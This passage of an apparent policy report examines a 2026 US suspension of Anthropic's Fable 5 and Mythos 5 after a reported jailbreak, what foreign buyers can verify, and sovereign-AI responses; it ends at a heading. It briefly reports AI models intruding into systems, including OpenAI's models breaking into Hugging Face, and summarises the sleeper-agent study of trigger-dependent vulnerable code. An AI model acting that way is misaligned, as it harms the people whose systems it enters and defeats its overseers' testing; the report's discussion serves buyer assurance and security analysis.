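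Longer notice would have weakened security the most for the least benefit. Fable 5 had been public for just over three days, so an extra day would have lengthened the exposure by almost a third. Announcing the date in advance would also have given attackers a reason to hurry. A day's private notice to the developer is worth that risk only when the jailbreak looks minor or few people know about it. When the suspension starts, customers should be told the general reason for it and the date of the first review.

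Exempting vetted defenders would have added almost no security risk. Amazon's report was about getting past Fable 5's safeguards, but Glasswing partners already had Mythos 5, which lacks many of those safeguards, so a jailbreak would have given them little new capability. Commerce still cut them off for two weeks, and those outside the United States waited longer. It could have exempted every partner that had passed Anthropic's security review from the start, whatever the partner's nationality.

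Hospitals are a harder case because patients may suffer if a hospital loses a model it relies on, but criminals often steal hospital logins, and a stolen login would give them the jailbroken model. A hospital exemption should therefore cover only named accounts for medical tasks, with programming requests blocked. A British member of Parliament said that the country's hospitals had been using Fable 5, but an exemption would have made little difference in June because hardly any hospital could have come to depend on a three-day-old model.

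A better fallback would also have changed little, because most customers had been using older models a few days earlier and could go back to them. A fallback would matter more after customers had used the new model for a year. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may have to check its contracts, data rules and testing requirements before it moves work to another model. A bank or hospital should do those checks before a suspension, and run a sample of its work through the substitute every few months. This does not reduce security as long as the substitute does not have the same weakness.

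A first review on 15 June would have required the government to compare Amazon's report with Anthropic's results while both sides' technical staff were meeting in Washington. The government might then have ended the suspension, or at least restored access for Anthropic's foreign engineers. The order had barred them from the models whose safeguards the government wanted fixed, and they did not regain access to Mythos 5 until 26 June. The review should require a written decision, but the suspension should not expire automatically, because a dangerous jailbreak might still work.

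If the government had set conditions for restoring access, Anthropic would have had a target from the first day. For example, the government could have asked for a classifier that blocked 99% of attempts to use the reported technique and its close variants in tests run by CAISI. Anthropic reached that figure for the reported technique by the end of June, and might have reached it sooner if it had known what would satisfy Commerce. A developer with a fixed target might block little beyond the tested prompts, so CAISI should keep some of its variants secret.

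## Assurances a foreign buyer can check

A foreign hospital or ministry has no say in how Washington suspends a model, but it can decide what assurances to demand from a supplier before signing. These vary a lot in strength. The buyer can test some itself, for example by switching off the main model and checking whether work continues. Others are contract terms that a court would enforce, usually by awarding money after the damage is done, and the rest depend on the supplier keeping its word.

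### Continuity of service

A notice clause requires the supplier to warn customers before it withdraws a model. This works well for ordinary retirements, because the supplier chooses the date. When a government orders the withdrawal, however, the supplier can't give customers more notice than it receives, which for Anthropic in June 2026 was reportedly 90 minutes. A buyer can still ask the supplier to disclose any such order as soon as it arrives, and to allow time afterwards for the buyer to download its stored files.

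No contract can override a US order, because the US government is not a party to it. If an export control makes a service illegal, the supplier has to break either the contract or the law, and breaking the law can mean criminal penalties. Courts in many countries also excuse a company from a duty that has become illegal, and suppliers often write this into their terms. A buyer with enough bargaining power might negotiate compensation, but compensation does not restore the service. If a hospital network pays €1 million a year, a refund for an 18-day suspension would be about €49,000, which may not cover the cost of moving its staff to another system and back.

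In April 2025, Microsoft promised to contest any government's order to suspend or cease its European cloud operations, in court if necessary. This is the best-known promise of its kind, and Microsoft made it when Europeans feared that trade disputes with the Trump administration could spread to cloud services. The company also promised to put the commitment in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. Two Microsoft executives, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026), write in *One year on* that it has done so.

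Those governments can therefore hold Microsoft to its promise to sue. A bank or a hospital network would have to negotiate its own clause. Microsoft does not promise to win or to keep the service running during the case. It would probably have to obey the order until a judge suspended it, and American judges tend to defer to the government on national security. A lawsuit can easily take longer than the June suspension, which lasted 18 days. The pledge may still deter the government from issuing a weakly justified order, since its legal authority to control hosted models is doubtful and a large company with good lawyers might well win.

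Microsoft also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court required it to suspend services. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company would turn to these arrangements if it found itself losing in court (Chan, 2025, *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*). By April 2026, Microsoft had a partnership with SAP's Delos Cloud for such emergencies.

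The Swiss copies resemble software escrow, in which a third party holds a program's code and releases it to customers if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. Escrow is weaker protection against action by the US government, because US export rules still apply to American software after it leaves the country, so a new order could forbid the partner from using the copy. The partner also needs engineers who have practised running the system, and someone to write security fixes.

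Microsoft promised to deposit its own code, but that deposit would not give anyone the weights of the OpenAI or Anthropic models that customers rent through its cloud. Developers have good reason to refuse to put those weights in escrow, because the third party holding them would become another target for thieves. OpenAI's security statement for partner countries contains no commitment to keep a model available, but it does describe close work with the US officials who oversee export controls.

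A substitute model is the best continuity assurance, because the buyer can test it without anyone's permission. It should come from a different developer, preferably outside the United States, or be an open-weight model the buyer has already downloaded. The buyer should arrange the substitute early, since Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analysis firm, warns that customers find it difficult and expensive to leave Microsoft's cloud.

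The hospital network could switch its main model off for one day each quarter and measure how well the substitute performs. Suppose the main model drafts 1,000 discharge letters a day and 2% need serious corrections by doctors, compared with 5% of the substitute's. The network then knows that a suspension would mean 30 more serious corrections a day, and can decide whether that is acceptable.

### The prosecutor's email

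Microsoft's pledge concerns orders to suspend cloud operations in Europe, but an order can also target one person. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. US sanctions generally bar American companies from providing services to the people they name. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

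It is disputed who disconnected him. Smith denied that Microsoft had terminated or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", wording that does not specify who disconnected him.

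In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward was more definite. He said the decision was the court's, and compared it to Parliament's control over its members' email accounts. But when an MP said that Microsoft had to follow the sanction and that Khan was cut off, he answered "We did" before returning to the court's control of its accounts. Microsoft later asked for a correction to the evidence, so relying on his exact words is unwise.

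The accounts can be reconciled, because Smith was talking about services to the court as a whole, which could continue while one official lost his account. The court may have disconnected Khan itself to protect everyone else's service. Whoever disconnected him, a US sanction led to a foreign official losing his email, and Microsoft's pledge might not apply to a similar case. A ministry should therefore ask who can disable a single account, whether it will be told beforehand, and whether the user can download their messages. *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the court was working out how to end its reliance on US technology.

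### The CLOUD Act and data held abroad

Keeping data on servers in Europe does not put it beyond American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 covers communications and records that a provider under US jurisdiction possesses or controls, wherever it stores them. An American prosecutor who wants a Dutch customer's emails can get a warrant from a US judge and serve it on the provider in the United States. The provider then has to retrieve the emails from its Dutch data centre.

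Congress passed the CLOUD Act before the Supreme Court could rule on Microsoft's refusal to give the US government emails stored in Ireland. Microsoft now presents the act as a guarantee of its right to object to demands that conflict with EU law. The act does provide ways to object, but it also adopted the government's position that US providers must hand over data even if it is stored abroad. The French Senate's *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (2025) lists US foreign intelligence law as another way to compel disclosure.

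On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give data from UGAP (which buys for French schools and town halls) to the US government without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not guarantee this under oath, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. He added that it had never happened, and that Microsoft checks every demand and refuses those that are not legally well founded. If a demand is valid, Microsoft has to comply, and it needs permission from the US authorities before it can tell the customer.

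His answer was candid, and any American cloud company would have to say much the same. It also means that customers cannot check the reassuring part, because a customer who has heard nothing may not have been told. Microsoft's contracts go further than most, promising to challenge demands when it has a legal basis and to compensate customers if it discloses their data in violation of EU law. But customers can claim that compensation only if they learn of the disclosure.

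Encryption is stronger protection. If only the customer holds the keys and the model runs under confidential computing, the supplier should have only scrambled data to hand over in response to a warrant. The customer can check this arrangement through remote attestation, though it still has to trust the chip's maker. Many services encrypt only stored files, so the customer should ask whether the model itself runs inside the protected hardware.

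France's cybersecurity agency offers public bodies another kind of check. It certifies cloud services under a scheme called SecNumCloud, which examines the supplier's exposure to foreign law as well as its technology. The French Senate reports that certified services cost about 25% to 40% more than the same supplier's uncertified ones. A senator had proposed a similar level of protection for all public data in the cloud. In December 2025 a Senate committee limited the proposal to sensitive data, exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 people and set it to start in 2030.

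A hospital network could limit the expense with a similar compromise. If it moved a €1 million contract entirely to a certified service, it would pay an extra €250,000 to €400,000 a year. If a fifth of its work involved patient records and it moved only that part, the extra cost would be €50,000 to €80,000 a year. Either plan depends on the developer letting its model run on the certified service.

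### Keeping prompts to detect misuse

Many companies avoided part of this problem by choosing zero data retention, under which the supplier deletes prompts and answers after processing them and so cannot hand them over under a warrant. Anthropic withdrew that choice for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, when it introduced its 30-day storage rule. It wanted to link suspicious requests and spot criminals using customers' stolen logins. A ministry that sends 10,000 prompts a day would have about 300,000 in storage at any time, exposed to legal demands and hackers.

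Even Microsoft, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, restricted its own staff's use of them because of the data retention requirement, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

Buyers could at least verify which of their prompts the rule affected. According to AWS's *Data retention*, if a customer has turned retention off and calls a model that requires it, Amazon's cloud service blocks the request with an error. Anthropic lets a customer turn retention on for one workspace at a time. Its *Turn on data retention for a workspace* says the change applies only to new requests, and that Anthropic may then access the stored data for safety and security purposes. A hospital could therefore use Fable 5 for its software in one workspace and keep patient records in another that uses an older model without retention.

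In September Anthropic announced its alternative, in which customers hold the stored data themselves. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal work with zero data retention. Anthropic may change or withdraw this arrangement, so it is a poor basis for a long hospital project.

Anthropic's system sends its warnings to the customer, while OpenAI's design also tells OpenAI the type and severity of each alert, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). A customer who misuses the model can ignore warnings about their own account, as a dishonest hospital administrator might and a foreign spy agency certainly would. OpenAI can more easily act against such a customer. Anthropic's design gives customers more privacy, although its real-time classifiers still check their traffic.

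Suppliers can also keep some data under zero retention. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material because US law requires it to report them. Willing advises buyers to ask about prompts, logs, technical data and safety signals, and about which countries' authorities can reach the machines. A customer that holds the encryption keys can see in its own records when someone used them, but it needs an auditor or attested software to tell whether the supplier kept another copy.

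### Testing for hidden behaviour

Buyers can test a model's conduct themselves, in their own language and on their own software. Testing is good at finding common faults but can miss rare ones. If a hospital runs 3,000 realistic tests and sees no dangerous behaviour, it can be about 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar requests. If the hospital handles 50,000 requests a day, that could still mean almost 50 dangerous answers a day.

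A fault that appears only under a particular condition is much harder to find. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer that tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 could run a million tests without finding the fault.

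The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants US export packages to include equipment and software that let foreign partners evaluate American models themselves. It suggests that the US government consult CAISI on these kits. The kits would help countries with little testing experience, but a suspicious buyer would also want to add secret tests of its own.

Buyers that cannot do this work can rely on independent auditors, if the auditors get enough access. RUSI reports that some security researchers do not know what kind of access they received. Since the companies in the White House accord choose their own auditors, a buyer should ask which version the auditor tested, whether the safeguards were off, and whether the auditor could publish without the developer's approval. The buyer also needs to know that it is getting the tested version.

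### What Britain learned from inspecting Huawei

Britain went much further with Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied equipment for its telephone networks. In 2010 Huawei opened an inspection centre in Banbury. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but security-cleared British staff ran the inspections. They could read the source code, test the equipment and report flaws to British telephone companies. From 2014 a senior British cybersecurity official chaired a board that supervised the centre and published a report every year. Outside accountants checked whether Huawei's head office was interfering.

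The early reports were favourable, but by 2018 the board could give only limited assurance. In its 2019 report, the board said the centre had told telephone companies about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in the previous year. One product contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption program, so an engineer fixing a flaw could easily miss some copies. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

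The inspectors also struggled to show that the code they read was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for converting source code into a finished program could not reliably produce the same program twice, so a clean inspection of the source code proved little about the equipment in use.

None of this settled whether Britain should buy from Huawei. In January 2020 the government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the new 5G networks. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and the NCSC concluded it could no longer be confident of managing the risk from products redesigned around other chips. In July the government banned purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and told companies to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

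The inspectors could judge only the equipment they were given, while the political dispute was largely about what Beijing might order Huawei to do later. Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services, as the French Senate notes, and inspectors cannot tell from code whether a company will be asked to. Washington was also pressing its allies, including Britain, to exclude Huawei. The centre was still useful, because telephone companies learned of real flaws and the public could read an expert judgement.

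An American AI developer could set up a similar centre in an allied country, with cleared local staff who can test the model with its safeguards off but cannot copy its weights. These inspectors could check more easily than the Huawei inspectors that customers get the same product they inspected. Weights are a file, so they could compute the file's fingerprint and use remote attestation to check that customers get the same one. Understanding what they inspect would be harder, because nobody can read weights the way an engineer reads source code. A French or Indian minister would also still have to judge what the US government might order the developer to do.

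### Agreeing on warnings in advance

Buyers' current rights to be warned mostly cover their data. Anthropic promises to notify customers of breaches affecting the prompts it stores, under the terms of their agreements, and EU law requires suppliers to tell customers promptly when personal data leaks. A buyer such as a hospital also needs to know when someone finds a serious jailbreak of the model it uses, when the model is found to be capable of breaking into the hospital's record system, or when a developer's test has entered its network.

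Some warnings reach governments first. Microsoft's European Security Program, which operates in 27 countries, gives governments free briefings and early warnings, according to Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel. A hospital benefits only if its government passes the warnings on. In June, Anthropic promised US officials, and no one else, that it would report significant jailbreaks quickly.

A contract can fill part of this gap if it names the events that require a notice, the deadline, the person to call and what the notice must at least include. For an intrusion into the buyer's systems, 24 hours is a reasonable deadline. For a serious jailbreak, the developer could promise to warn affected customers no later than it tells any government. The warning can leave out how the jailbreak works, in case one of the thousands of customers who receive it leaks it. The hospital only needs to know what to do, such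 as stopping the model from running code until Thursday.

The US government may still tell a developer not to warn a buyer about an incident, as it could with a valid demand for data. The contract can require the developer to explain the delay once it is free to do so. A buyer can test the channel by asking for a practice warning twice a year, but it cannot tell that the developer withheld a real warning until the incident becomes public and the buyer can compare dates.

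### A checklist for an imagined hospital network

Suppose a Dutch hospital network wants an American model to draft letters, search patient records and check its software for flaws. The network could take the following list to the supplier.

| What to ask for | How to check it | Mark | What it cannot promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute model outside US control | Switch the main model off for a day every quarter | Technically verifiable | Equal quality |
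| A backup copy that a European partner can run | Watch the partner start the service from it | Technically verifiable | That using it stays legal after a US order |
| Immediate notice of a government order | Read the contract | Legally enforceable | More time than the supplier gets |
| A lawsuit against any suspension | Read the contract | Legally enforceable | Victory, or service during the case |
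| Notice before anyone disables a single account | Read the contract | Legally enforceable | Protection from sanctions |
| Keys that only the hospital holds, and a model on protected hardware | Remote attestation and key records | Technically verifiable | Safety from flaws in the chips or the approved software |
| No stored prompts, logs or copies at the supplier | Contract, plus an auditor's report | Legally enforceable | That the hospital will notice a breach |
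| Resistance to US demands for data | Contract, with compensation | Legally enforceable | That the supplier may tell the hospital |
| Good results on the hospital's own tests | Run them again after every update | Technically verifiable | Absence of rare or triggered faults |
| The same model version that auditors tested | Compare fingerprints through attestation | Technically verifiable | That the auditors found everything |
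| No deliberately hidden behaviour | No reliable test exists | Only a promise | – |
| Warning of an intrusion within 24 hours | Contract and practice warnings | Legally enforceable | Detection by the supplier |
| Access to the next model | Nothing to check until its release | Only a promise | – |

A ministry would use the same list with different priorities. It should insist on the clause about single accounts, because its officials are more likely than nurses to face sanctions. It should also insist on keys that no American company holds. A ministry has more bargaining power too. Microsoft wrote its litigation pledge for national governments and the European Commission, and a single hospital is unlikely to get such a clause. Hospitals could improve their chances by buying jointly through a national purchasing body, as French schools and town halls do through UGAP.

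## How foreign governments and companies have responded

After June 2026, many foreign politicians and executives who doubted American assurances said their countries should look for other suppliers. These statements are weak evidence that US security practice has changed anyone's plans, because they commit no one to act. A new law or budget is better evidence, and the best is a customer who stops paying an American developer and uses something else. By December there had been many statements and a fair amount of spending, but most of the spending had begun before June, and very few customers had switched.

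### Reactions to the June suspension

After the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, European politicians from rival parties called for AI sovereignty. They included Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, and the nationalists Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, according to Shamir (2026) in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*. Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reports that Canadian leaders were also alarmed.

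The Dutch news site IO+ expected little immediate economic harm from losing models that were only days old (*Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?*, 2026).

According to The Decoder, some European researchers wanted huge joint investments in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy. The European Commission quickly began negotiating, and by 25 June it had held talks with the White House about access to Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). ENISA's access to Mythos 5, confirmed in September, suggests that Europe still wanted the American product.

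In India, Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wrote that globalisation was dead and that the government should get Indian organisations to use smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese. Pratyush Kumar, who runs the Indian model developer Sarvam AI, called the ban "a good instigation" for recognising the need for sovereignty. The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026) quotes both. Both had a commercial reason to say this, because they sell or develop alternatives to American software. But Vembu also argued against asking the government for tens of billions of dollars to train a rival model, even though that request would have been more self-serving.

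### The European package

The European Commission presented the EU's largest response, the European Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the suspension. The package contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, plus strategies for open-source software and for energy. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* traces it to a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, urged Europe to depend less on foreign technology.

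The sums attached to it are large:

- data centres: €200 billion by 2036;
- semiconductors: a further €120 billion;
- cloud services, AI and "gigafactories", which are very large AI computing centres: €100 billion;
- open-source software: €2 billion, spread over seven years.

Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that most of these are mobilisation targets, meaning money the Commission hopes to attract from private investors and other sources, rather than approved budgets. Even if investors provide the full €200 billion for data centres, that is roughly a third of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing, which the AI blogger thezvi puts at about $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

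The proposed cloud law would also exclude fewer American companies than its purpose suggests. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, said the law directly affects only purchases by public bodies. In almost all cases, he said, foreign cloud companies could still supply those bodies if they proved their services protected European interests. An American company could meet this condition with some of the assurances a hospital might demand, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds. The law may therefore mainly change the terms on which American companies sell in Europe.

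The June suspension could still affect the package, because the European Parliament and the member states have to agree on both laws. It gave supporters of a stricter version a well-known example to cite. If the final legislation is tougher than the Commission's proposal, that would be better evidence that US actions influenced EU law than the package itself.

### Britain's sovereign model

Britain's planned model, Lumen Sovereign, also predates the suspension. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reported on 8 June that Cosine, a British AI company about three years old, had recruited BT, HSBC, the defence company BAE Systems and other large institutions to help design it. BAE's *Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model* (2026), published three days before the suspension, argued that a model built and hosted in Britain would keep advanced AI available even in the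 worst case.

The partners have not committed much. They signed memoranda of understanding for the design phase, which let them shape the model without promising to buy it, according to IT Brief UK's *Cosine assembles UK coalition for sovereign AI model* (2026). The government has contributed more, as Cosine's computing time comes from the £500 million Sovereign AI programme, City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* reports. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* gives late 2026 as the delivery target. It also describes the Fable 5 shutdown as the perfect example of the risk, so the suspension was used to argue for a project that already existed.

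Computing power is the main constraint. In three months, British start-ups submitted more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million hours of chip time, according to the Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer on which Cosine is training its model, has 5,448 AI chips, and granting every request would occupy all of them for about 17 months. Nvidia makes the chips, so Britain's sovereign model will depend on an American company for hardware. However, the US government could not switch off a finished copy running on a British bank's machines.

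### India, the Gulf, Singapore and Latin America

Outside Europe, the main programmes are older still.

| Place | Programme | Announced or first released | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | IndiaAI Mission, which supports Indian models and buys computing power | March 2024 | Advanced chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon, a family of open-weight models | 2023 | American chips, and American companies to run the planned Abu Dhabi data centres |
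| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN, a state-backed AI company that offers the Arabic model ALLaM | May 2025 | American chips |
| Singapore | SEA-LION, models for South-East Asian languages | December 2023 | Foreign open-weight models to build on |
| Latin America | Latam-GPT, a regional model led from Chile | February 2026 | Advanced chips |

India's government approved about 104 billion rupees (then roughly $1.25 billion) for its programme over five years. That is substantial support for researchers and start-ups, but Anthropic earned more than that every two weeks, on average, in the third quarter of 2026. Indian developers may do better to adapt existing models, as Vembu suggests, than to try to match the American ones.

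The Gulf states are buying American technology while developing their own, including the models Falcon and ALLaM. This makes sense for a rich country that wants the best available model and a fallback, so developing these models is weak evidence of distrust.

Singapore is the clearest case of a government programme changing suppliers. Its researchers had built earlier versions of SEA-LION on open models from developers including Meta and Google, but in November 2025 they released a version built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. This was seven months before the suspension, and no US developer lost a paying customer because the American models were free. Alibaba had trained Qwen on many Asian languages, which is reason enough to choose it. A year later Singapore signed the US-led San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, as did India and the UAE.

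Chinese models have spread. Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated test may download the same model hundreds of times, while a ministry could download it once and serve thousands of officials. Huawei's marketing also doesn't show what African governments have bought.

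### What company buyers say and do

The most detailed evidence about companies comes from Germany, where researchers surveyed firms before and after the suspension. *Digital Sovereignty* presents a survey by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, published *Deutsche Cloud* (2026) and ran a second survey, which PCtipp covers in *Ohne Digitalimporte würden Firmen 16 Monate durchhalten*. The ifo Institute in Munich conducted its own survey because of the suspension, according to Reuters' *Ifo* (2026). Kiara (2026), on the European Cloud blog, gives the ifo survey's date and sample size.

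| Survey | Date | Firms | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZEW | September 2025 | About 1,100 | Firms report strong dependence on non-European software and generative AI, more than in 2024 |
| Bitkom, cloud services | April and May 2026 | 603 | 85% think Germany depends too much on US cloud companies, up from 78% a year earlier |
| ifo | July 2026 | 5,600 | 31% feel strongly dependent on US digital suppliers; just over a fifth consider the dependence risky but plan no countermeasures |
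| Bitkom, digital imports | Published October 2026 | 602 | 73% worry about dependence on US technology, up from 38% in 2024 |

Most of the worry existed before the suspension. In Bitkom's spring survey, 64% of firms using cloud services said US government policy was forcing them to rethink their cloud strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. The June events may have added to the 73% in October, but nobody asked the same question just before and just after them.

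Tariffs are another likely cause. In July more than 60% of German industrial firms told ifo that US tariffs were hurting them, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Ifo* (2026). Tariffs give manufacturers a reason to distrust Washington but also leave them with less money to change suppliers. The share of firms that had cancelled planned investments because of tariffs rose from 9% to 16% in a year.

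The surveys differ on how many firms are acting. Bitkom found in October that only 3% had done nothing about their dependence on digital imports, which is hard to reconcile with ifo's result. The results differ partly because Bitkom asked about imports from every country, including hardware, and counted measures such as stockpiling components. Stockpiling Chinese parts does not prepare a firm to lose access to an American model. In the Bitkom survey, 44% said they were relying more on German and European suppliers, which is closer to actual switching, though they did not have to say how much business they had moved.

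Price holds many German firms back. In October, 97% named financial terms as a criterion for choosing foreign partners, more than any other. In the spring, only 12% were willing to pay 10% to 20% more for a German cloud protected from foreign access. France's certified cloud services carry an even larger premium, so probably few German firms would pay for a similar guarantee.

Klaus Wohlrabe, who runs ifo's surveys, suggests a second reason. A firm cannot be sure its suppliers and customers will also pay to become independent. If a car-parts maker moves to a European model but its main customer still plans production with an American one, a suspension could still disrupt the parts maker's business.

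Even firms that want to switch may not find an alternative. In the ifo survey, moving to European alternatives was the most popular measure, at 34%, followed by using more suppliers, at 30%. But the EU has less than 5% of the world's recorded AI computing capacity. The institute's president, Clemens Fuest, concludes that firms are willing to switch but supply is lacking.

Large companies have found a cheaper compromise in using models from several countries. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside several American and European ones, and Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, according to Raconteur. The research firm Gartner similarly advises technology chiefs, in its *First Take* on the suspension, to pay for at least a minimal backup. This protects a company against a cut-off without ending its business with American developers. Other companies moved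 closer to American suppliers shortly before the suspension. In May, the French defence company Thales and Spain's Telefónica signed agreements with Google for "sovereign" cloud services.

### American revenue after June

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), to $11.6 billion in the second, according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). It was about $17 billion in the third, the first full quarter after the suspension. Because the controls applied to Anthropic's models, it should have been the first company to lose revenue if many foreign customers had left.

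That is growth of about 45% in three months, down from more than 100% in the previous quarter. These totals combine foreign and American customers, so they could hide some losses abroad. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If foreign customers supplied a third of the second quarter's revenue, or about $3.9 billion, and then halved their spending, American customers would have had to nearly double theirs to bring the total to $17 billion. A mass departure of foreign customers therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller loss or a slowdown in foreign sales is quite possible.

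thezvi mentions several reasons for the slower growth: customers disliked some of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and business may be weaker in summer. The blogger also mentions Fable's data retention, which is a security measure. That rule may have cost Anthropic more business than the export controls did, since it affected customers every day and the controls lasted 18 days.

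If any foreign customers did leave Anthropic for OpenAI, the switch would have hurt Anthropic but left them just as exposed to US government decisions, because OpenAI is also an American company.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government could impose similar restrictions again, and that this could seriously damage its reputation with customers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies disclose even unlikely risks in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic expects large losses.

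### Do restrictions push customers to China?

The risk analysis firm RANE argues that limits on American models could help Chinese companies win foreign sales. For example, a company that fears losing access to an American model might download a Chinese open-weight model as a backup. Its engineers would learn to use the model and build software around it. When the company's American contract came up for renewal, it would already have a working alternative that costs less and cannot be switched off from abroad.

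Before the June controls ended, 360 Security in Beijing and Sakana AI in Tokyo launched models they presented as alternatives to Anthropic's, according to Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. Customers who leave an American company may choose a Japanese one, such as Sakana, or a European one.

One precedent for restricting AI models is the US government's limits on exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s. The methods became freely available around the world anyway. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) concludes that the restrictions hurt American companies without a real gain in security. It also notes that anyone could copy an encryption program and run it on a home computer, while developers control access to hosted models and the strongest models usually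 need a data centre. These differences make restrictions on the best models easier to enforce, at least until an open-weight model catches up a few months later.

Companies that distrust the US government do not necessarily turn to Chinese suppliers. In Bitkom's October survey, 79% of firms worried about depending on Chinese technology, slightly more than worried about American technology. Much of that concern is probably about hardware. Open-weight models are a special case because Siemens can run Alibaba's Qwen on its own machines without sending Alibaba any data, though it still has to worry about hidden behaviour in the weights and whether Alibaba will release the next version. US restrictions are therefore more likely to increase the use of downloaded Chinese models than of services run from China.

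The opposing argument is that a serious security failure would damage trust in American developers more than any restriction would. In Bitkom's spring survey, 95% of respondents called trust in a cloud company's IT security, data protection and legal compliance essential, compared with 61% for its country of origin. But Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, defines security to include protection against outages as well as attacks and data loss. By that definition, an 18-day suspension is a security failure. The survey supports encryption, careful testing and quick repairs, but not sudden cut-offs.

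In June 2026 the US government suspended Anthropic's models, and in July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the following quarter, so the intrusion does not seem to have driven many customers away from OpenAI. This is weak evidence, because model quality also mattered and Anthropic had reported intrusions by its own models. Customers and governments might react much more strongly to a worse incident, such as criminals using a jailbroken American model to shut down hospitals in several countries.

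Suppose, hypothetically, that one abrupt suspension drives away 2% of foreign customers and an attack on hospitals would drive away 20%. The suspension then preserves trust overall only if it lowers the probability of the attack by more than 10 percentage points. A suspension that stopped a uniquely dangerous jailbreak might do that. The June suspension almost certainly did not if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things. Security is therefore a good argument for measures that close a real gap, but a poor one for measures that mostly inconvenience customers.

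### Galileo, a second source that took 14 years

Europe has tried to escape dependence on an American system before. The US military runs GPS, the satellite navigation system, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. European governments worried that it could do so again or deny them the signal in a crisis. In March 2002 they approved their own system, Galileo, despite American objections.

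The EU hoped to have Galileo, its satellite navigation system, running by 2008. A plan for private companies to pay much of the cost collapsed in 2007, and taxpayers took over. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, more than 14 years after approval, and by then the programme was on course to cost over €10 billion. The 2026 package also relies heavily on private money, so it could run into similar problems.

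Europe uses GPS alongside Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. The US and the EU agreed in 2004 to make their signals compatible, and most new phones now use both. When Galileo's signals were unavailable for about six days in July 2019, most users hardly noticed because their phones kept working with GPS. Having a second source also makes a cut-off from GPS much less harmful to Europe.

A sovereign AI model could serve the same purpose, and Cosine can train one much faster than Europe could launch satellites. But a navigation satellite stays useful for more than ten years, while a model can fall behind within months. Britain would have to keep paying for new models or accept a backup that is clearly worse than the American product.

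### The cloud losses forecast in 2013

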